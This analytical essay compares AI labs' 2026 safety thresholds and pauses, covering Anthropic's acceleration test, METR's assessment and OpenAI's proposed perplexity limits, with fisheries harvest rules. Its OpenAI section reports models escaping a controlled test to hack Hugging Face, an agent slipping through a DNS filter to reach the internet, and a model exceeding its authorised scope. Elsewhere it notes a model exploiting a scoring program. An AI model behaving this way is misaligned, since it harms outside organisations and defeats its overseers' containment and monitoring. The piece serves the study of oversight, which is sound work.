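Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) give the later estimates, which are mostly a little below 2:

| Date in 2026 | Where the estimate appeared | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | 1.86–4.3 |
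| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | less than 2 (1.97 by METR's calculation) |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| November | METR's assessment | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |

Anthropic and METR used different data and methods, and the errors are large, so the differences between these figures don't show that progress slowed after April and then sped up again.

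A company could also track the share of its research that AI leads, but that wouldn't measure how fast the field moves. If AI led a quarter of the work and that quarter took people no time, they would finish the whole in three-quarters of the time, or about 1.33 times as fast. The share would also leave out the help that researchers get from AI with the work they still lead. METR's interviews suggest that this help matters more, since staff reported that research was advancing mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions.

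### METR's view from inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the pace of AI progress and its cause. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined results from released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

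They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The estimate of 1.9 in the table comes from Anthropic's capability index. It is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models whose training finished between July and October.

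These unreleased models make the trend harder for outsiders to see, and checking the faster trend requires results that only Anthropic has. In April, Anthropic described its method as reproducible from public scores, but thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

The estimate also depends on how analysts treat the benchmarks. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic's threshold refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whether to measure Anthropic's own pace or the whole industry's, and the choice between them could decide the result.

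The choice of baseline could also lower the ratio. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025, its baseline period, may have been unusually slow, while the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained one. If that pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Chan and Huamani caution in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and not extend to messier work.

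### Who or what caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

That is short of the "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" that Anthropic argued against in April. But the July policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% surely qualifies. On METR's figures, then, meeting the threshold now depends mainly on whether the pace has really doubled, rather than on the cause.

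The estimate of 80% is still a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. With the exponent implied by Anthropic's April calculation, that would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is roughly comparable to METR's figure. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company.

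Anthropic could get better evidence by withholding its newest model from some research projects, chosen at random, and comparing their progress with that of the other projects. Managers of duck hunting rarely run such experiments because hunters would lose a season. Anthropic would lose some research speed, but its chief executive has said publicly that he wants the industry to slow down.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since a disclosure rule that accelerates everyone would defeat its purpose.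 The redactions leave the public relying on one outside group, which takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access.

Even people with access disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded in her own name in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold "has already been crossed".

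### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic disclosed its decision in documents for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was also considering changes to its policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

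On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are consistent because the earlier one was only about that model, while the announcement was about the direction of the company's research.

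Acting on expectations makes sense when measurements lag by months, and the margin formula includes an allowance for growth for the same reason. But a forecast is even harder to check than a trend, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It is also unclear whether Anthropic must obtain outside review yet, since the policy requires it for models that Anthropic has judged to cross the threshold.

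The company's most concrete response went beyond what the policy lists. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

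A 14-day wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, but with three internal models finishing training between July and October, it slows progress only modestly. The delay to training probably matters more. Anthropic took both steps voluntarily, so they show how it chose to respond, not what its rule would require of another company.

### An earlier and simpler trigger

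Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding versions of the same measures. For example, the company could start complete logging and give an outside reviewer its private data whenever the slope ratio exceeds 1.5, whatever the cause of the faster pace.

All three ratios published in April were above 1.5, so this trigger would have required action seven months before the November announcement, without anyone having to settle whether people or AI had made the advances. If the cause turned out to be human research, Anthropic would have done some unnecessary monitoring but would not have delayed a model. Anthropic considers the overall pace useful for ruling out danger, because AI can't be causing an acceleration if there isn't one.

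Such a trigger would work only if the company fixed the breakpoint, the benchmarks and the set of models in advance, as tuna fishery managers do with their formula. METR's data from October gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on the analysis, so anyone who chose the analysis afterwards could pick one that gave the result they wanted.

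## OpenAI's pauses of 2026 and its proposal for shared thresholds

Most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after a model got into a system it should have stayed out of. The company stopped some of its work until it had dealt with the cause and, unlike Anthropic, didn't have to analyse a trend first. Such an incident is an unusually clear signal, but it comes late. A rule triggered only by a serious incident has no safety margin, because it takes effect after the kind of event it is meant to prevent.

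### The pauses from July to November

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its staff then checked each kind of work and let it resume once they considered it safe.

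OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It cited the July breach and early evidence from a capability test that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

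OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and monitor more of its models' activity. Before starting the largest run, it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model was aligned, meaning that it behaved as intended and responded to human oversight. It started the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI didn't publish a standard for how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence met a fixed requirement or the company had become comfortable with what it had.

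The next incident came on 20 September, when OpenAI was training an agent to find information about a person using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent looked for a way onto the live internet and found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent reached a public chatbot, tried a simple question about France, and then sent 18 requests for help with its task. An automatic safety switch did not go off, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after they received an alert.

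OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, its staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and carry out further attacks on the system to look for others. These conditions were more specific than those in August, though OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met them. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company also abandoned its training of the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

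The September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account, so it had ended by early October.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, without waiting for an incident. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

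| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | What it wanted before resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research, July | Breach of Hugging Face | Secure conditions for each kind of work | Resumed in stages; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | The breach and the early evidence about Astra | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring | Paused for two weeks |
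| Largest planned reinforcement learning run, August | The same | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Started on 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, September | An agent reached the internet | A confirmed repair and further test attacks | Resumed after 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | A model that meets its safety standards | Still a cited example of a model held back on 18 November |

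OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. The November post describes a more regular procedure, which still gives no outside body a veto. It includes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, so it is unclear which decisions must go to either group.

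OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it appears not to have published a revision by the end of November. The current framework dates mostly from December 2023. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in September that such policies had concentrated on finished models and neglected the dangers of developing them. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a way to codify its new practices for training. Until OpenAI publishes a revision, the current framework applies, and the company has said that this framework already requires it to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard.

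### What OpenAI learned, and when

Before July, OpenAI had monitored mainly its employees' use of frontier models and its frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what that model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had therefore relied on a rough judgement of capability to decide which models to monitor.

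The new rule depends less on such judgements. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. That is a substantial increase, but a model no longer goes unmonitored because its hacking skill was misjudged.

By September, OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, before important training runs. The safety case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did alert staff, but they were slow to act. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes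 that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert was highest-priority, staff took five times as long as that rule allowed.

OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch. But it shortens only the time between the order and the halt. People still have to decide to give the order, and that decision may have taken most of the two and a half hours.

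Writing down assumptions before a run is similar to how duck managers record forecasts before each count, because later events can clearly contradict them. But duck managers compare rival models and adjust how much weight they give each one even in an ordinary year, whereas OpenAI mostly replaced a single assumption after it had failed.

An escape is also much stronger evidence about containment than a month without one. Suppose OpenAI thinks its containment system is equally likely to be sound, in which case a model escapes in 1% of months, or to have a serious gap, in which case a model escapes in 10% of months. One escape would raise the probability of a gap from 50% to 91%, but one month without an escape would lower it only to 48%. Lowering it to 10% would take about 23 months without an escape. By then the company would be running much stronger models, so those months would be weak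 evidence about the current danger.

Deliberate attacks are much faster. If each attack has a 50% chance of finding a gap that exists, four independent attacks that find nothing lower the probability of a gap from 50% to about 6%. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that they should be isolated from. This is close to active adaptive management, with experiments that take few resources and harm nobody. If all the attackers are versions of one model, however, their attacks may not be independent, because they may all overlook the same gap.

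OpenAI discovered the July problem only after its models had harmed other organisations. The September incident did little damage and was closer to a near miss. The company found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra at an earlier stage, in its own tests. It also caught problems with another model, built for long-running tasks, during limited use by employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that its tests before deployment had missed them. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

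A company could add a safety margin to an incident rule by also pausing after near misses, such as a model probing a network filter without getting through. This would interrupt work more often, and it would be effective only if staff had a reason to report near misses that nobody else had noticed.

### The proposal of 30 November

OpenAI can impose these rules only on itself. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI systems become, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

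Under the second idea, every leading developer would bear the burden of proof that Anthropic accepted for Claude Opus 4, for continued development as well as release. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman suggest that the proof should concern monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Altman and Brockman chose this criterion because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The criterion is demanding because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives accurately. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Pachocki has acknowledged this limitation.

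The proposal leaves out most of what a working rule would need. It gives no figures for the thresholds, doesn't name anyone to judge the evidence, and sets no penalty for a company that goes ahead anyway. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

Parts of the proposal appeared earlier. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, and that an international authority should inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits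 on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the November version to an essay that Pachocki had published eight days earlier, in which he asked for shared measures of progress and of monitoring. The main addition is a signal, perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The company has decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

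### What perplexity measures

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the true token at position $i$, after reading everything before it. Suppose a model gives the true tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average negative logarithm is $2\ln 2$, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so a model would reach a threshold when its perplexity fell to an agreed value.

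Perplexity moves smoothly because it averages over a great many tokens, and each one contributes a little more when the model becomes slightly more confident in the right answer. A pass-or-fail task gives no credit for such improvements. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a single mistake ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Perplexity on those steps | Chance of completing the task |
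|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 1.02 | 13% |
| 99% | 1.01 | 37% |

The table assumes one token per step and that the model's probabilities match its success rate. Task success stays near zero and then jumps, while perplexity falls steadily, which makes perplexity easier to extrapolate. Measuring perplexity also avoids the problem METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, because there is no scoring program for a model to exploit.

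In the same table, a drop in perplexity from 1.05 to 1.01 looks trivial, but it takes the model from almost certain failure to success more than a third of the time. Perplexity can therefore measure progress precisely without indicating when a dangerous ability will appear. As with training compute, someone still has to find out from earlier models which abilities tend to appear at which perplexity. People also don't assign probabilities to tokens, so there is no obvious perplexity at which a model is as smart as a person. That makes perplexity an awkward unit for a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

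Perplexity is also a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds. Initial training teaches a model to predict text, which is what perplexity measures, but reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. Its predictions of ordinary text may stay the same or get worse while it becomes much more capable. A regulator who had measured only the perplexity of the base model behind DeepSeek's R1 would have missed R1's much greater skill at mathematics. A developer that wanted to stay short of a threshold could put more of its computing power into reinforcement learning, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with export limits.

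Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could fill this gap. But the other evaluations have the faults that make people want a signal like perplexity.

Perplexity also depends on the choice of text. Computer code is usually more predictable than fiction. Suppose model A has a perplexity of 3 on code and 12 on fiction, and model B has 4 on code and 8 on fiction. If half the tokens in the test come from each, A scores 6.0 and B scores 5.7, so B looks more capable. If 80% of the tokens are code, A scores 4.0 and B scores 4.6, so A looks more capable. A model will also predict test text better if that text was in its training data than if it were new text of the same kind.

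Companies that divide words differently will get different results on the same text. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, with a negative natural logarithm of 400. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other splits it into 200, their perplexities are about 5.0 and 7.4.

These last problems have fairly simple remedies. The companies could divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text written after the models were trained, and run every company's models on it. Since one year's text may be harder to predict than another's, it could also test an old reference model on each new collection and record how much better the newest models did. The proposal doesn't specify the text, the unit or who would do the measuring. Until companies agree on these, their published figures may not be comparable.

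### Why a lone pause might not help

Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They say the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. The worry is partly commercial, but there is also a safety argument, because a careful company that pauses may let a careless one take the lead.

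In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe from a very powerful AI system depends on which company builds it first. A careful company has a 70% chance of being first, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a rival has a 30% chance, with a 6% risk. The total risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%. If the careful company pauses to improve its safeguards, it halves its own risk to 1% but raises the rival's chance of being first to 60%. The pause therefore increases the total risk to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.0%. If both companies pause and halve their risks, their chances of being first stay the same and the total falls to 1.6%.

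In the example, the careful company can still reduce the total risk by pausing alone, as long as the rival's chance of being first stays below 44%. A pause of 11 days or two weeks probably doesn't raise a rival's chance that far. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in September, after its August pause. A six-month pause might raise it enough, but no leading company has tried one.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

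Anthropic's first policy required it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI had already made an exception of this kind. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that under its revised framework, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Altman has since written that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. It will be worth checking whether the rewritten framework keeps the exception.

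Anthropic's defence is essentially that stopping alone may hand the lead to a developer with weaker safeguards. GovAI's point about honesty also supports the change, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false assurance.

The main objection is that a commitment like this may rarely apply. Only one company can have a significant lead, and when the leading companies are close, as they were in 2026, none of them has to pause, even if they would all prefer a joint pause. Each company also judges its own lead from what it knows about its rivals' unreleased models, and has a commercial reason to conclude that the lead is small. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its February article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

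That title turned out to be too strong. OpenAI paused in August and September, and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November although its policy didn't require it to. Companies will apparently slow down for weeks without being required to, at least after a frightening incident or a worrying result in their own measurements. But they don't all respond to the same events. Days before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post finding that both companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

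A shared threshold would avoid the deadlock, because each company would have to meet the same condition when its own model reached the agreed level, whether it got there first or third. The agreement would have to include every company near the frontier, and somebody would have to check the measurements. Altman has argued that companies can start without new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Governments have so far offered more help than enforcement. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AISI proposes to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, but says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

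## Comparing the cases, and the limits of borrowing from harvest rules

A threshold shared by every leading AI company would resemble an international fishing quota, because both restrain competitors who could each gain by exceeding the limit. The table compares the five AI cases with the two from resource management.

| Case | Signal | Who measures it | Trigger | Action | When errors show | Can people undo them? |
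|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing quotas | Surveys, catch rates, DNA matches | Scientists, partly from fleets' data | Fixed ranges in a formula | A new quota | After several years | Often, but the northern cod closure lasted 32 years |
| Mallard hunting | Spring counts of ducks and ponds | Government survey crews | Counts in a published table | A longer or shorter season | After a year or two | Usually, because mallards breed quickly |
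| Compute thresholds | Training compute | The developer | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | Notify, test, report | When someone notices a model that the threshold missed | Regulators can move the threshold, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Safeguards when tests can't rule out danger | Capability tests | The developer | Failure to rule out danger | Filters, access limits, security | Within weeks for hacking, perhaps never for biology | Developers can remove needless filters but can't undo an attack |
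| Time horizons | Length of tasks that models complete | METR, AISI | Rarely any; 7 hours in the earlier example | Prepare safeguards | After weeks or months | Developers can stop needless preparation but can't recover lost time |
| Anthropic's doubling test | Slope of a capability index, and judgement about its cause | Anthropic, with checks by METR | A doubled pace, partly from automation | Security projects, logging, reports | After months | As for time horizons |
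| OpenAI's pauses | Incidents and internal tests | OpenAI | An escape or a bad test result | Pause training, tool use or release | Within hours or weeks | OpenAI can end a pause but can't undo a breach |

In every case, people act on something easier to observe than the danger itself. The cases differ most in who measures it. Government crews count mallards, and scientists collect the DNA used for two of the three tuna signals. In four of the five AI cases, the company that wants to build or release the model also measures it.

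The harvest rules also leave less room for dispute, because they turn a reading into a number of tonnes or days, and anyone can check whether a country or state complied. The AI rules mostly turn a reading into a duty to test, report or add safeguards, and it is much harder to check whether a safeguard such as a filter is good enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that existing thresholds specify what developers must do as capability rises, but include little about who may obtain that capability.

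### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

If fishery managers set a quota too high, they can cut the next one, and the surviving fish will usually breed, but an AI model's abilities don't shrink when its developer stops training. This is probably the most important difference between the two fields, though it is smaller than it looks.

Depleted fish stocks don't always recover. *Incorporating Climate Change Impacts Within Harvest Strategies* (Bessell-Browne, Punt and colleagues, 2025) describes several depleted species off south-eastern Australia. Managers banned targeted fishing of some of them more than 15 years ago, and those species still show no evidence of recovery. Fisheries managers set limit reference points well above zero partly because of cases like this, so their rules already account for losses that may be permanent.

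AI developers can also reverse some releases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer who keeps the weights can patch a hazardous model or withdraw it. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b because it published the weights, and people download the model more than 3 million times a month. Publication also removes the feedback that harvest rules depend on. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers who publish weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source.

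A rule should therefore have a lower trigger for publishing weights than for offering access through the developer's servers. Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 40 hours, and people who download a model will eventually double its horizon twice through further training and better tools. If acting too late is 20 times as bad as acting needlessly, the allowance for measurement error is one more doubling, and the trigger is 40/2³, or 5 hours. If acting too late is 200 times as bad, because nobody can correct the mistake after publication, the allowance grows to about 1.5 doublings and the trigger falls to about 3.5 hours.

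The level of capability that counts as dangerous can also rise. If defenders use a model to find and repair flaws in their software, the same hacking skill becomes less dangerous a year later. This is the closest AI equivalent to a stock regrowing, and a good argument for releasing hacking tools to defenders first. It is less reassuring for biology, where vaccines and better ventilation take much longer to deploy than a software patch.

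### Learning without a catastrophe to learn from

Tuna managers get new readings before setting each quota, so they can find out that a rule is failing in time to save the stock. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, and years without one would be weak evidence that a rule works. A rule that allowed a 2% chance of catastrophe each year would have a 55% chance of running for 30 years without one.

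Mengesha argues that other fields, such as nuclear safety, built up their ability to respond through experience, and that AI governance can't safely do the same because the harms may be too severe and the time to respond too short. He proposes instead a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would make the filer act, what it would do, and what resources it would commit. The public authority running the registry would review the plans for gaps and overlaps, and an independent panel would choose the emergencies.

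People can also learn from smaller events. OpenAI learned a good deal from its near miss in September. A developer can also forecast next quarter's test scores, the number of successful jailbreaks or the time staff will need to stop a runaway agent, and compare each forecast with the result. This feedback would improve estimates of growth and measurement error, but it would help much less in estimating the danger level, because a developer can observe near misses without finding out how close they came to a catastrophe.

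### What a simulation test for AI rules would need

The members of CCSBT tested their formula on simulated tuna before they adopted it. They could do this because biologists broadly agree on how a fish population works: fish are born, grow, breed and die, and boats remove some of them. There is no agreed model of how AI research produces abilities or how those abilities cause harm.

The nearest thing is a calculation of expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply three numbers for each type of attack:

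$$\text{expected harm} = N \times P \times h$$

Expected annual harm is $N \times P \times h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm from each success. The calculation compares this harm with and without AI, then multiplies the result by an exposure factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights.

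For hacking, analysts can base these numbers partly on breach reports and practice attacks, though the estimate of yearly global cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues use has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. There are almost no biological weapons attacks to count. Anterola and colleagues conclude that experts can refine their guesses but can't check them against attacks that have never happened. They therefore propose no numerical threshold for biology.

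Fisheries scientists face a milder version of this problem, because climate change is making their population models less reliable. One of their failed attempts to adapt was to compare a stock with the size it would have today if it had never been fished, instead of with its historical size. When warming makes a stock less productive, this comparison level falls too, so the stock looks healthier than it is. The rule seems fair to fishermen because it doesn't hold them responsible for the effects of warming. But Bessell-Browne and colleagues report that in simulations with declining productivity, it led to heavier fishing, smaller stocks and slightly larger catches.

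A trend rule for AI can fail in the same way. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 30% every year, and a rule requires action when the pace is double the previous year's. The pace more than doubles within three years, but the rule never requires action. Anterola and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline from a fixed period. A moving baseline is better for choosing which companies to inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art.

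A more successful approach was to keep the rule simple and account for uncertainty in the simulations used to test it. Scientists tested the southern bluefin tuna formula, without adding a climate term, on simulated stocks affected by climate change. The formula still worked under the changes they had identified, and they kept the exceptional-circumstances clause for anything else. An AI regulator could likewise test a simple rule under different theories of AI progress without first deciding which is right.

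The regulator would need a measurable objective, such as "at most a 5% chance that anyone releases a model above the danger level without safeguards in the next three years, with as little needless delay as possible". The simulated futures should include steady growth, acceleration, sudden jumps and plateaus. Analysts could drop any simulation that fails to reproduce the test results since 2023.

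They would also need a model of how tests detect danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, provide one. They place all dangers on a single scale and give the tests at each level $u$ a detection rate $r(u)$. The estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the danger level is $y^*$ and a model has really reached $y$, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

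$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger level is 5, and a model has reached 10. If the detection rate is 0.5 throughout, the chance of missing the crossing is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. If testers have few tests for levels above 6, and the rate there is 0.1, the chance is $e^{-0.9}$, or 41%. If the danger level is also in the poorly tested range, for instance at 8, the chance is 82%.

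A regulator therefore needs reliable tests above the trigger as well as below it, because later tests can reveal a crossing that earlier ones missed. METR's older tasks were reliable up to about 16 hours, which left 1.2 doublings of usable tests above a 7-hour trigger and none above a 40-hour danger level.

Bova and colleagues' model leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to weigh the downsides of needless action. It also requires detection rates that nobody has. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer these rates from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. An analyst would have to try a wide range of values, as fisheries scientists do for natural mortality.

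The simulation must also include how companies respond to the rule. In one of Bova and colleagues' scenarios, companies pay for good tests at first, then cut back under competitive pressure. The danger estimates improve for a while, then fall far behind the actual danger just after models pass the danger level, when people have come to trust the estimates. A simulated pause should also affect rivals' progress, just as a simulated catch affects the number of fish the next year.

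Even a good simulation compares only the rules someone thought to include. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for better rules for harvesting walleye, a freshwater fish, over simulated periods of 1,000 years. The search found rules that considerably improved on the standard sliding scale. Such a search would be riskier for AI, because a rule tuned closely to a poor simulation might do well only through the simulation's errors.

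### Three rules on three paths

A very small version of such a test can use the 40-hour danger level and 7-hour trigger from the section on time horizons. Reviews come every three months, safeguards take another three months to build, and horizons normally double every four months. A developer starts with a 2-hour model and has a new one ready to release at each review. There are three candidate rules:

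- Under the level rule, the developer starts building safeguards when the measured horizon reaches 7 hours.
- Under the trend rule, it starts when the horizon has grown at least twice as fast as normal since the last review, which means by 1.5 doublings.
- Under the precautionary default, it starts unless it can show that the horizon is below 7 hours, using tests hard enough to have revealed a longer one.

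On the steady path, the horizon at successive reviews is 2, 3.4, 5.7, 9.5, 16, 27 and 45 hours. On the jump path, it doubles three times between the month 6 and month 9 reviews, from 5.7 to 45 hours. On the stuck path, the true horizon follows the steady path, but the tests run out of hard tasks, so the reading stays at 5 hours from month 6.

| Path | First model above 40 hours | Level rule | Trend rule | Precautionary default |
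|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Month 18 | Month 9 | Never | Month 9 |
| Jump of three doublings | Month 9 | Month 9 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Reading stuck at 5 hours | Month 18 | Never | Never | Month 6 |

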